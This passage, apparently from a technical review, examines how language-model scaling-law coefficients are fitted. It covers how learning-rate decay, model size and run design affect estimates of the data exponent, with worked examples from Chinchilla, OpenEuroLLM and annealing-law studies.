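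They also tested the idea by training about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five text collections. A narrow design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. A varied design combined ten model sizes with 12 token counts, so its ratios ran from below 1 to about 55. They fitted four scaling laws to the runs in each design and predicted the losses of the same held-out runs, which used larger models or more tokens. The varied design was more accurate in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons, and its average error was 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the narrow design. The narrow design fitted its own training runs more closely, so closeness of fit did not reliably indicate which design would predict better.

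The 1,500 comparisons are not fully independent, because they consist of 50 combinations of text, scaling law and training pass, each fitted 30 times from different random starting points. The varied design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations, which is still a strong result for models of this size. However, in a smaller experiment where the narrow design used ratios of 10 to 15, the varied design had the lower error in only 19 of 30 comparisons.

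Kricheli and colleagues also drew equal-sized subsets from ten collections of losses published by other groups, some with much larger models. The varied subsets did better about half the time. The algebra shows that one ratio is too few, but it is still uncertain how much a full grid improves on several ratios for large models.

The problem may explain why Gadre and colleagues' fit to five runs, four of them at the same ratio, implied an implausible balance between model size and data. Their full set of runs, which covers many ratios, passes the test if every ratio gets equal weight.

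### How far fitted coefficients can move

Good coverage isn't enough to estimate β and B reliably. The Chinchilla runs pass the ratio test by a wide margin, but both estimates changed considerably when Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refit the scaling law.

They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes in the original fit. The fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that it stopped too early. The published paper then rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the predicted data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

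Stopping early also made the coefficients look far more certain than they were. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would require about 600,000 training runs, but the original team probably made fewer than 500. The refit puts the optimum at about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the original paper's other two methods. Other researchers had already built on the old coefficients. In a summary of their work, Besiroglu and colleagues list several of Epoch AI's own earlier estimates among the results affected.

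Even the corrected coefficients vary greatly in precision. The standard error is 0.02 for β and 0.03 for E, but 1,293 for B, which is estimated at 2,085. B means little on its own, because a small change in β can offset a large change in B. A change in E can offset changes in both, which is how the original fit and the refit predict similar losses for Chinchilla with very different data penalties.

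Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this freedom affects forecasts. They applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla data, and then searched for other coefficients that fitted at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

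Some of that range comes from imperfect searching, since the standard fits had errors 2 to 180 percent above the lowest achievable. But a better search wouldn't remove all of it. In a synthetic example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1 percent of the best possible fit but differed 75-fold in the compute needed.

With token counts as varied as Chinchilla's, the data exponent β depends little on how researchers count parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper were ambiguous by up to 15 percent. The optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter under all three readings of the counts. When they deliberately distorted the counts by adding or subtracting a constant, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, but β and B stayed within their error bars.

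Few studies have so many runs. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Of the papers that gave the number of data points behind each law, most used fewer than 50.

### One model size and many token counts

The constant-rate substitute has two advantages over a set of runs that all have 20 tokens per parameter. Only D changes along the loss curve of a single model, so the benefit of more data can't be confused with the benefit of a larger model. The parameter count doesn't enter the fit, so errors in the count don't matter.

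Researchers also build full scaling laws from such curves. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) fits a separate data curve for each of four models with 160 million to 1.7 billion parameters, from test losses recorded during the first 50 billion tokens of training. It then fits a curve for model size.

Videau and colleagues apply the same principle in a low-compute sampling plan they call the L-shape. On a chart of model size against token count, its runs lie along the two edges that require the least compute. The runs with the smallest models mainly determine B and β, and the shortest runs mainly determine A and α. The plan took about a tenth of the full grid's compute on their first grid and about a fifth on their second.

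Fitting the coupled law to only the low-compute runs in the L-shape gave nearly the same data exponent as fitting it to the full grid. On the second grid the exponent was 0.63 in both cases, and on the first it was 0.33 instead of 0.39. The L-shape fits predicted the loss of longer runs with average errors of 1.35 and 0.55 percent, which were lower than the additive law's errors when it was fitted to all the runs.

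Small models can therefore supply good estimates of the data terms, but the other arm of the L-shape, the runs at many model sizes, is needed to estimate A, α and the coupling exponent k. Extending the result to larger models requires all three. A forecaster with a published curve for one model has only part of one arm and no runs at other model sizes.

The exponent from such a curve may also be specific to the model. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted a separate data curve to each model size in the recovered Chinchilla data. The exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, excluding two extreme values, with a mean of 0.41. A single additive fit to all the sizes gave an exponent of 0.37. The separate curves had about a sixth of the squared error of the joint fit.

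Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that an exponent that varies with N is more accurate, but they point out that separate curves should fit better because they have many more constants. The data contain only 245 runs across dozens of model sizes, so each curve is fitted to a handful of points, and some of the spread in the exponents is probably noise.

### The merged floor

Under the additive law, the floor L0 of a single model's curve is the sum of E and A/N^α, and the curve alone can't separate the two terms. With the refitted Chinchilla coefficients, an 8-billion-parameter model has a floor of 1.99 nats, of which 1.82 is E and 0.17 comes from the model's limited size. The curve would be the same if E were 1.99 and there were no size penalty, so it can't show whether a larger model could get below that floor.

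L0 is hard to estimate because the loss gets close to it only after far more training than anyone does. A lower L0 with a smaller exponent can give almost the same curve over the range of the data. The next table shows two such curves for a 1-billion-parameter model. The first uses the refitted Chinchilla coefficients. The second has an exponent of 0.25, with its other two constants chosen so that the curves meet at 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens.

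| Training tokens | Loss with exponent 0.366 | Loss with exponent 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2.372 | 2.372 |
| 316 billion | 2.304 | 2.308 |
| 1 trillion | 2.259 | 2.259 |
| 10 trillion | 2.211 | 2.196 |
| unlimited | 2.174 | 2.115 |

Between 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens, the curves are never more than 0.004 nats apart. After 1 trillion tokens, more data could lower the loss by up to 0.085 nats on the first curve and 0.144 on the second, about 70 percent more. Averaging the thousands of losses in a training log could reduce random noise enough to reveal a difference of 0.004 nats. But a slight change in the mix of text, or a learning rate that suits one part of the run better than another, could easily change the loss by that much.

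Fitting a longer stretch of the curve helps distinguish the two curves. At 10 billion tokens, the second curve is about 0.06 nats below the first, which would be easy to detect. But the early part of a run may not follow the same power law as the later part, so including it can introduce a new bias in the exponent.

Fixing the floor in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the exponent then depends on the chosen value. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.044 with the floor set to zero and 0.065 with a fitted floor of about 0.99. These exponents describe how loss falls with compute, but the exponent for data depends on the floor in the same way. Barkeshli and colleagues made a similar comparison across the Pythia model sizes and found that leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the squared error almost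 ten times as large. Fitting a straight line to the loss on logarithmic axes is therefore a poor way to estimate the data exponent.

The coupled law has a similar weakness. On Videau and colleagues' first grid, the fitted E is 0.03 under the coupled law and 0.45 under the additive law. They don't interpret the lower value as evidence that loss could fall almost to zero. When k is below 1, the predicted loss flattens more slowly, so the coupled law can fit the same runs with a lower E. None of the runs went far enough to show where the loss levels off.

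Videau and colleagues also tried fitting only the differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels E. For the most distant runs, this reduced the additive law's error from 2.46 to 0.79 percent on one grid and from 5.17 to 3.67 percent on the other. But for longer runs on the first grid, the error rose from 1.98 to 2.61 percent, and the method didn't consistently improve the coupled law. On a single model's curve, taking differences also cancels L0, but the exponent still has to be estimated from how quickly the curve bends.

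### How the slope depends on model size

The slope of the curve is easier to estimate than its floor or exponent. In the table above, both curves fall by 0.112 nats between 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens. The useful slope is dL/d(ln D), the change in loss per unit of ln D, because proportional changes in data are the natural unit. Doubling the data adds 0.69 to ln D.

Under the additive law, only the data term changes with D, and the slope is

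dL/d(ln D) = −βB·D^(−β)

This formula does not contain N, so the slope estimated from any one model would apply to every other model trained on the same text with the same recipe.

For the coupled law, let u stand for the sum of the two penalties, A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β), so that L = E + u^k. By the chain rule, the slope is k·u^(k−1) times the slope of u. Only the data term of u depends on D, which gives

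dL/d(ln D) = −kβB·D^(−β)·(A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β))^(k−1)

The last factor depends on N through u. When k is below 1, the factor's exponent is negative, so the factor grows as u shrinks. A larger model has a smaller u at the same token count and therefore a steeper slope. In a small overtrained model, the size term keeps u large no matter how much data the model receives, so its curve understates how much the same data would reduce a larger model's loss.

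The table compares two model sizes as their training data doubles from 100 to 200 billion tokens. It uses the coefficients that Videau and colleagues published for their second grid (A = 5.3 × 10^6, B = 7.1 × 10^6, α = 0.73, β = 0.63, k = 0.31 and E = 1.14). These are rounded averages over several fits, so the results are illustrative.

| | 200 million parameters | 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
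| Tokens per parameter before doubling | 500 | 50 |
| Size term A/N^α | 4.62 | 0.86 |
| Data term B/D^β before doubling | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Loss at 100 billion tokens | 2.83 | 2.32 |
| Loss at 200 billion tokens | 2.80 | 2.25 |
| Fall in loss, coupled law | 0.029 | 0.068 |
| Fall in loss, additive law | 0.053 | 0.053 |

According to the coupled law, the larger model gains 2.3 times as much as the small model from the same 100 billion extra tokens. The additive law, fitted to the same grid, predicts the same gain for both models, between the coupled law's two values. Applying the small model's slope to the larger model, even if that slope was measured correctly, would predict less than half of the larger model's improvement, which is a bigger error than the additive law makes.

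Comparing exponents instead of slopes would be even more misleading. Under the coupled law, the loss of a fixed-size model approaches a floor of E + (A/N^α)^k, but the distance to that floor isn't a pure power of D. Its local exponent is close to β when the size term dominates, as in a strongly overtrained model, and close to kβ when the data term dominates. In the example, the local exponent at 100 billion tokens is 0.60 for the small model and 0.51 for the larger one. The small model has the higher exponent but gains less from the data because it is already much closer to its floor.

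The size of the effect depends heavily on the set of runs. With the coefficients from the first grid, the larger model gains only 1.3 times as much as the smaller one in the same comparison. The difference should generally be even smaller in data with k closer to 1, such as the original Chinchilla runs. A forecaster therefore can't determine from a single curve how much to adjust its slope for a larger model.

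With curves from two sizes in the same model family, the forecaster could test the additive law directly by comparing their slopes at equal token counts, without estimating a floor or an exponent. If the decay gain changes with training in the same way at both sizes, equal slopes would support the additive law, and a steeper slope for the larger model would indicate coupling.

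## Loss before and after learning-rate decay: controlled comparisons

Whether a constant-rate curve gives the right data exponent depends on how the decay gain changes during training. Two groups have measured the gain across many training settings and reached opposite conclusions.

### Two measurements of the decay gain

The case for leaving out decay comes from diffusion language models, which learn to restore text in which some tokens have been hidden or replaced with random ones. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) wanted to search over learning rates and batch sizes at every model size. A separate decay for every training length would have required much more compute, so they left decay out. Their 510 runs covered five model sizes from 25 to 570 million parameters, five ways of corrupting the text and seven batch sizes. Each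 run gave the loss at every training length up to its own.

They justified this with smaller tests on models of 25 and 85 million parameters. In some runs, the learning rate decayed to zero over the last 20 percent of training. In one test they fixed the number of tokens, varied the learning rate and batch size, and found that the best values were nearly the same with and without decay. In another they compared decayed and constant-rate losses at several points of a run, and the two curves had the same shape. Decay lowered the loss by 2.45 percent, with a 99 percent confidence interval of ±0.138 percentage points. They concluded that researchers can safely estimate scaling laws without decay and apply the 2.45 percent reduction afterwards.

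The same percentage also fitted three much larger runs, two with 3 billion parameters and one with 10 billion. These runs ended with a decay and were not also continued at a constant rate, so von Rütte and colleagues extrapolated the constant-rate loss over the last 20 percent of steps. The extrapolation probably introduced little error, because under the refitted Chinchilla equation, a 10-billion-parameter next-token model would improve by only about 0.013 nats over the last 20 percent of a run of that length.

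A bigger limitation is that each large run shows the gain at only one token count. The 6ND rule implies that the three runs used at most about 40 tokens per parameter, so they provide no evidence about gains in heavily overtrained models.

Eight months later, Ajroldi and colleagues tested the claim on next-token models and rejected it. They used the OpenEuroLLM runs, which have nine training budgets from 6 to 300 billion tokens. Learning rates ranged from 0.00025 to 0.004 and batch sizes from 16 to 1,024 sequences, though not in every combination. For each budget, they compared the loss after decaying the learning rate over the last 20 percent of training with the loss at a constant learning rate at the same token count.

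The gain from decay was generally larger at higher learning rates and smaller with larger batches, which makes sense if decay mainly removes fluctuations caused by noisy updates. At the same settings, larger models consistently gained more than smaller ones. The gain also tended to increase with training length. This result matters most for estimating a data exponent, but Ajroldi and colleagues did not fit an equation to the increase, so there is no general estimate of how fast the gain grows.

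| | von Rütte and colleagues | Ajroldi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | diffusion | next-token |
| Sizes with both losses measured | 25 and 85 million parameters | 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters |
| Decay | last 20 percent, to zero | last 20 percent, to 0.00001 |
| Learning rate across model sizes | rescaled for width and depth | same set of values for every size |
| Decay gain | 2.45 percent throughout | varies with settings, size and training length |
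| Best learning rate after decay | unchanged | up to about 4 times higher |

### What could explain the disagreement

The training text and the form of the decay are unlikely causes. Both groups trained on Nemotron-CC, a public collection of web text, although Ajroldi and colleagues used only its high-quality part. Both lowered the learning rate to zero or very close to it over the last fifth of training.

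The choice of learning rates could explain the effect of model size. Ajroldi and colleagues compared models at equal learning rates, but a rate that suits a small model is often too high for a large one. In their fit, the rate that gave the lowest loss after decay fell as N^(−0.417), so it was about 4.5 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest. At a shared rate, the large model was therefore training at a high rate for its size, and decay reduces loss more when the rate is high.

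The diffusion models were trained with CompleteP, which rescales the learning rate with the model's width and depth so that one nominal setting works at every size. This would remove much of the size effect, so the two results on model size may be compatible. The gain could depend on size at a fixed learning rate and still be roughly constant when each model has a suitable rate.

For the diffusion models, the best learning rate rose roughly as the 0.34th power of the batch size. A higher learning rate increases the gain from decay and a larger batch reduces it, so the two effects could also partly cancel when researchers raise both.

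The effect of training length is harder to reconcile. Von Rütte and colleagues also tracked the gain over a single run with fixed settings and found no change. Their runs may have been too short to reveal a slow increase. The runs in their main grid lasted 50,000 or 100,000 steps, which comes to about 52 billion tokens at the largest batch size, compared with up to 300 billion for OpenEuroLLM.

Weight decay could also explain why the results differ. Von Rütte and colleagues turned it off, which lets the parameters keep growing during training. An update of a given size then changes them by a shrinking proportion, much as if the learning rate were slowly falling, and this could keep the gain from learning-rate decay from growing. Ajroldi and colleagues used AdamW, which normally includes weight decay. Neither group tested this explanation.

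The 2.45 percent figure may also not carry over to ordinary next-token language models, even if it is exactly right for diffusion models. Diffusion training adds its own randomness, because the same text can be corrupted in many ways. The diffusion loss is also an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, rather than the cross-entropy that next-token models minimize.

For forecasts about next-token models, the OpenEuroLLM evidence deserves more weight than the diffusion evidence because it comes from the same type of model. Its largest model with both losses measured is also 20 times the size of the largest such diffusion model. The evidence covers overtraining too, for example with a 125-million-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens, or about 960 per parameter. Forecasters usually work with the loss curve of one run with mostly fixed settings, and the gain from decay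 tended to grow in such runs.

### Choosing the learning rate from constant-rate losses

Decay can also change which training settings look best. In the OpenEuroLLM runs, the constant-rate loss was always lowest at a learning rate of 0.00025, the smallest value in the search. After decay, the best rate was up to about four times higher. The shift could be larger, because a smaller rate might have given a lower constant-rate loss. Smaller batches also often did better after decay.

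Suppose a model has a constant-rate loss of 2.60 nats at a low learning rate and 2.64 at a high one. If decay lowers the first loss by 0.04 and the second by 0.10, the final losses are 2.56 and 2.54. The higher rate gives the better final model, but a researcher who compared only constant-rate losses would choose the lower one.

Scaling studies often keep the lowest loss for each combination of model size and token count. Doing this with losses measured at a constant learning rate may select runs whose learning rates are too low to produce a good model after decay. Subtracting a standard estimate of the improvement from decay doesn't correct this, because decay lowers the loss less at those low rates. If the resulting error changes with the number of tokens, the data exponent will also be wrong.

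A developer presumably chooses the learning rate of its main run to suit the finished model, so the rate is higher than the one that would minimize the loss at a constant rate. The loss curve an outsider reads from such a run can therefore lie well above the decayed losses, and the loss falls more during decay than it would in a run with a lower rate.

### How a changing gain distorts the slope

Let g(D) stand for the decay gain after D tokens. If the constant-rate loss is L0 + A·D^(−γ), the decayed loss is

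L_decayed = L0 + A·D^(−γ) − g(D)

and its slope is

dL_decayed/d(ln D) = −γA·D^(−γ) − dg/d(ln D)

The first term is the slope of the constant-rate curve. The second is the part that the constant-rate curve misses.

If g is a fixed number of nats, the second term is zero and only the floor changes.

If g, the reduction in loss from decay, is a fixed fraction p of the constant-rate loss, the decayed loss is (1 − p)·L0 + (1 − p)·A·D^(−γ). The floor L0 and the coefficient A shrink by the same percentage, and the exponent γ stays the same. With p at 2.45 percent, the constant-rate curve overstates the benefit of extra data by about 2.5 percent, which is negligible next to the other uncertainties.

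In the OpenEuroLLM results, g tended to grow with D, so the loss curve at a constant learning rate, from a run with fixed settings, probably understates the benefit of more data.

The size of the error depends on how the change in the gain compares with the benefit of the extra data, and for overtrained models that benefit is small. Take an 8-billion-parameter model whose training data grows from 1 trillion to 15 trillion tokens, the amount that Meta used for Llama 3 8B. With the unrounded coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, the data penalty is

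2085.43 / (10^12)^0.3658 = 0.0850 nats at 1 trillion tokens

2085.43 / (1.5 × 10^13)^0.3658 = 0.0316 nats at 15 trillion tokens

The 14 trillion extra tokens therefore lower the loss by only 0.053 nats, from 2.076 to 2.022. These are losses after decay, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to finished runs. If decay lowered the loss by 2.45 percent, or about 0.05 nats at both points, the constant-rate losses would be 2.128 and 2.073. The model would then have almost the same loss after 15 trillion tokens at a constant rate as after 1 trillion tokens with decay.

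The exact benefit of the extra data is uncertain this far from the original runs. With the rounded coupled-law coefficients that Videau and colleagues published for their second grid, the same increase in data would lower the loss by about 0.09 nats, and the gain from learning-rate decay would still be more than half that much.

The next table shows what a forecaster would see on the constant-rate curve if the true benefit were 0.053 nats. The first two rows use a constant gain, one in nats and the other as a percentage. The other rows use hypothetical changes in the gain, because nobody has published a measured gain for such a long range of training.

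| Gain at 1 trillion tokens (nats) | Gain at 15 trillion tokens (nats) | Fall in constant-rate loss (nats) | Error in the estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.053 | none |
| 0.052 (2.45 percent) | 0.051 (2.45 percent) | 0.055 | 2.5 percent too high |
| 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.043 | 19 percent too low |
| 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.028 | 47 percent too low |
| 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.063 | 19 percent too high |

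If the gain from decay rises by a fifth between 1 and 15 trillion tokens, from 0.050 to 0.060 nats, constant-rate losses understate the benefit of the extra data by 19 percent. Over nearly four doublings, that rise is only 0.0026 nats per doubling. When Ajroldi and colleagues trained their smallest model with five different random seeds, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0027 nats at the best settings and up to three times as large at high learning rates or small batch sizes. Some of this noise should cancel when the decayed and constant-rate losses come from the same checkpoint, but such a small rise would still be easy to miss in a small study.

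The narrow confidence interval around 2.45 percent doesn't rule out a drift either, because it presumably describes the uncertainty of the average gain, and individual gains can vary more widely. If the gain always stayed within the interval, however, the error would be modest, since a rise from bottom to top would hide about 9 percent of the benefit in this example.

If the gain from decay grows with data, the exponent fitted to constant-rate losses can be too high. For example, if the gain rises from 0.050 to 0.060 nats linearly with the logarithm of the token count, a power law with a floor, fitted to the constant-rate losses at 1, 3.9 and 15 trillion tokens, has an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.37. This higher exponent is not evidence that data helps more. It arises because the constant-rate curve flattens too early, so the best fit has a high floor that the loss approaches quickly.

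The error grows beyond the range of the data. Under the true equation, training on more than 15 trillion tokens can reduce loss by at most a further 0.032 nats, but the constant-rate fit predicts only 0.018. This is a 43 percent underestimate, compared with 19 percent within the observed range. Reporting only the exponent would cause the opposite error, making data seem more valuable than it is.

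The drift can also differ between model sizes, which would distort a comparison of their slopes. A larger gain in the larger model would not affect the comparison if it exceeded the smaller model's gain by a constant amount throughout training. But if the larger model's gain grew faster, its constant-rate slope would be too shallow by more than the smaller model's, which could hide real coupling between size and data.

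### Why constant-rate runs can still find the right model size

Some of the confidence in constant-rate training comes from earlier work on a different quantity, the compute-optimal model size. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) investigated why the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues and the Chinchilla law predict such different optimal model sizes. Both laws describe the optimal model size N as a power of training compute C, N ∝ C^a. The exponent a is 0.88 in the 2020 law and about 0.5 in the Chinchilla law, under which model size and data grow equally fast.

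Porian and colleagues began with a setup similar to the 2020 one and changed it step by step. They did more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. The table shows the exponent after each step for models trained on the RefinedWeb text collection.

| Training setup | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| similar to the 2020 study | 0.84 |
| also counts the compute used by the final layer | 0.71 |
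| also shortens the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| also adds a cosine decay matched to each run's length | 0.57 |
| returns to a constant rate, but tunes the optimizer for each model size | 0.50 |

The tuning in the last row covered the learning rate, the batch size and the length of the optimizer's memory. With these settings, the fitted optimal model size for Chinchilla's training compute was 77 billion parameters, close to Chinchilla's actual 70 billion. Adding decay had changed the exponent by only 0.03. The schedule mattered much less than the other three changes, although Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that unsuitable learning-rate schedules were a major reason for the 2020 result.

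This is good evidence that constant-rate runs can show how to divide compute between model size and data. It is weak evidence about the data exponent. Under the additive law, the best model size grows with the exponent

a = β / (α + β)

which depends only on the ratio of α to β. The refitted Chinchilla values give a = 0.51. If both exponents were half as large, a would be the same, but a 15-fold increase in data would leave 61 percent of the data penalty instead of 37 percent. Constant-rate runs could therefore recover the correct a from a badly wrong β, as long as α was wrong by the same factor.

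The trends in the OpenEuroLLM runs suggest another reason why the best model size is less sensitive to decay. Researchers find the best size by comparing models trained with the same compute, so larger models receive fewer tokens. A larger size tends to increase the decay gain, while shorter training tends to reduce it. If these effects roughly cancel, decay lowers all the losses by similar amounts and the same model still has the lowest loss. Along a single model's curve, only the number of tokens changes, so there is no opposing effect of size to cancel the change in decay gain.

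Porian and colleagues found that decay did affect the loss. Its benefit grew with compute, and it also seemed to make the loss fall faster with compute. Like the OpenEuroLLM finding, this implies that constant-rate curves understate progress. But model size and training length both grew with compute in this comparison, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of data.

The constant-rate losses also gave an unreliable estimate of the loss floor. The best loss at each level of compute fitted a power law with a floor of 2.01 nats and an exponent of 0.106, but adding two measurements at lower compute changed these to 1.68 and 0.092. The floor was therefore uncertain by about a third of a nat, even though the same tuned runs gave a precise exponent for model size.

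The constant rate was attractive because it used less compute. Each of these experiments took about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOPs at a constant rate and 3.0 × 10^20 with cosine decay. The difference is smaller if the alternative is a set of decay branches.

### Short decays at several token counts

Fitting the curve only to losses measured at the end of decay branches avoids any assumption about how much decay lowers the loss. Hägele and colleagues published comparisons of such branches with cosine runs in 2024, and their results made branching a credible replacement for training every model from scratch.

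The cost is easy to calculate. Let f be the fraction of each token budget spent on decay. With budgets D1 to DK, the main run has to reach (1 − f)·DK tokens, and the branches add f times the sum of all the budgets:

total tokens = (1 − f)·DK + f·(D1 + D2 + … + DK)

If each budget is double the one before, the sum is a little less than 2·DK, so the total is slightly below (1 + f)·DK. Separate runs would take almost 2·DK, and a constant-rate run without branches takes DK. With a decay over the last 20 percent, measuring the decayed losses therefore takes at most about 20 percent more training than reading the constant-rate curve.

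The nine OpenEuroLLM budgets are closer together, so branching takes more compute. The budgets add up to 818 billion tokens, and branching would use about 404 billion, with 240 billion for the main run and 164 billion for the branches. A constant-rate run to 300 billion tokens would use about a quarter fewer tokens than branching.

Ajroldi and colleagues report that the decay runs used roughly 78.6 percent of their total compute, much more than the 41 percent or so that this schedule implies. The lower figure fits better with their other estimate, that the schedule used about half as much compute as separate cosine runs, because 404 billion is about half of 818 billion. The higher share may reflect details of how they ran or counted the experiments. If the higher share is correct, there is more reason to skip the decays, particularly in a search that repeats them for many learning rates and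 batch sizes.

For a developer who is training a large model anyway, branches can add little compute. During a run of 15 trillion tokens, branches that end at 1, 2, 4 and 8 trillion, each with a decay over its last tenth, would add 1.5 trillion tokens, or 10 percent of the run. Keeping the decay at the same fraction of every budget is important because otherwise the effect of the decay could appear in the fit as an effect of the data.

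The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Poolside, which develops coding models, used decay branches to choose the learning rate for Laguna XS.2. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only 3 billion of its 33.4 billion parameters for each token. Poolside trained four smaller models of the same type, with 2 to 16 billion total parameters, at six learning rates. For each model and rate, it fitted a power law with a floor to the decayed losses at five token budgets between 30 and 480 billion. Forecasters fit the same kind of power law to constant-rate curves.

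Poolside extended each curve to 960 billion tokens, only twice the longest measured budget. For each model and budget, it then fitted a parabola to the losses at the six learning rates to find the best rate. It left out cases where the parabola was too flat to have a clear minimum. At a fixed batch size, the best rate fell as D^(−0.27), roughly halving between 30 and 480 billion tokens. Ajroldi and colleagues also found that longer training favored lower rates when the batch size stayed the same.

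All the decay branches from one main run share its learning rate, so they don't remove the bias from settings that suit only one training length. Researchers can instead do main runs at several learning rates, take the lowest decayed loss at each token count, and fit the curve to those points. But each additional rate needs its own main run and branches, so the full search takes several times as much compute as a single curve.

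Poor tuning may also affect comparisons with other schedules. Poolside reports that WSD runs with naively chosen settings sometimes did worse than well-tuned cosine runs with the same compute. A branch's loss can then be higher than a developer would get from a dedicated run, even after the learning rate has fully decayed.

Five points are also few for fitting three constants. If one loss is off by a few thousandths of a nat, the exponent and the floor can both shift noticeably. A constant-rate curve has thousands of points and much less random error. Poolside used its curves to compare learning rates, which requires less accuracy than forecasting how much more data would help, because an error shared by all six curves hardly changes which one is lowest.

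A researcher can get the detailed shape from the constant-rate curve and use a few branches to measure how the gain changes along it. Even two branches, one early and one late, would show whether the gain is roughly stable or changes enough to matter. For the 8-billion-parameter example, keeping the error in the benefit below 10 percent would require measuring the change in the gain to within about 0.005 nats.

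Ajroldi and colleagues released the checkpoints and losses from all their runs, so a more direct test is already possible. They did not compare data exponents fitted to the constant-rate losses with exponents fitted to the decayed losses. Making that comparison at fixed settings, and again with the best settings for each token count, would show how much of the growth in the gain from decay remains after proper tuning.

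## Formulas and theories that link loss to the learning-rate schedule

A forecaster wouldn't need decay branches if a formula could predict how much decaying the learning rate would lower the loss at each point of a constant-rate curve. Several groups have published formulas that predict the loss at every step from the whole learning-rate schedule. These formulas work well, but they contain constants that a forecaster can't estimate from a constant-rate curve. The theories behind them also don't establish whether the schedule changes only the level of the loss or the data exponent too.

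### The annealing law

The simplest formula comes from Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*. "Annealing" is another word for lowering the learning rate. For a given model size and batch size, the loss after s steps is

L = L0 + A·S1^(−α) − C·S2

Here α is the exponent for training progress, not for model size, and C is a fitted constant, not compute.

S1 is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, or the area under the schedule, so a step at half the rate counts half as much. It roughly represents how far the optimizer has moved the parameters. The term A·S1^(−α) replaces the data term in an ordinary scaling law.

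S2 is the annealing area, which depends on how far the rate has fallen and how long ago. If the rate drops by a small amount δ, S2 grows by δ at that step, λδ at the next, λ²δ at the one after, and so on. Tissue and colleagues set the decay factor λ to 0.999. With that value, the total effect of the drop on S2 approaches 1,000δ, and about 95 percent of it occurs within 3,000 steps.

They included this delay because, in an experiment where they lowered the learning rate and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate started rising. They suspected the optimizer's memory of past updates, but changing one of AdamW's memory settings made no difference, and they didn't find the cause.

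At a constant rate η, S2 is zero and S1 is η·s, so the law becomes

L = L0 + A·η^(−α)·s^(−α)

Forecasters fit this curve to the constant phase, with γ equal to α. The exponent is the same for tokens and steps because the two are proportional when the batch size is fixed. C drops out of the equation when the learning rate is constant, so constant-rate runs of any length cannot determine it. Estimating C requires at least one run in which the rate changes.

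For a model with 594 million parameters (not counting its embedding table), a peak rate of 0.0002 and batches of 4 million tokens, Tissue and colleagues obtained

L = 2.628 + 0.429·S1^(−0.550) − 0.411·S2

After 20,000 steps at the constant rate, S1 is 4 and the loss is 2.628 + 0.429 × 4^(−0.550) = 2.828 nats. If the rate instead falls linearly to zero over the last 4,000 steps, it averages half the constant rate during those steps. S1 is then 3.6, which raises the loss by 0.012. The annealing area is 0.151, which lowers the loss by 0.062. The decayed loss is therefore 2.778, and the decay gain is 0.050.

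The next table repeats the calculation for longer runs, each with a decay over its last 20 percent. Only the first row is within the range of the fit. The gains are calculated before rounding.

| Steps | Tokens (billions) | Constant-rate loss | Decayed loss | Decay gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 80 | 2.828 | 2.778 | 0.050 |
| 80,000 | 320 | 2.721 | 2.650 | 0.071 |
| 320,000 | 1,280 | 2.672 | 2.593 | 0.078 |

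The gain grows because a longer decay gives each drop in the learning rate more time to take effect, although the total effect can't exceed 0.082 nats. It also grows because the progress lost by training at a lower rate matters less once the loss curve has flattened.

Between 80 and 320 billion tokens, the constant-rate loss falls by 0.107 nats and the decayed loss by 0.128, so the constant-rate curve understates the benefit of the extra data by 17 percent. For the next fourfold increase in tokens, it understates the benefit by 12 percent. A power law with a floor, passing through the three decayed losses, has an exponent of 0.59, compared with 0.55 for the constant-rate curve.

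In the OpenEuroLLM runs, the decay gain tended to grow with training length. This may be partly because the decay always took the last 20 percent of training, so longer runs also had longer decays. Under the annealing law, if every run had a decay of 4,000 steps, the gain would grow less but still rise from 0.050 nats at 20,000 steps to 0.061 at 80,000.

Tissue and colleagues fitted the formula to one constant-rate run and one cosine run of 20,000 steps, then used it to predict the loss curves of 60,000-step runs with other schedules. The average error was about 0.2 percent, or roughly 0.005 nats. That is impressive for a formula with four fitted constants, but it is about as large as the tolerable error in the change of the gain for the 8-billion-parameter model discussed earlier. They also report a good prediction for a much more overtrained model, with 1.7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion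 tokens.

### The Multi-Power Law

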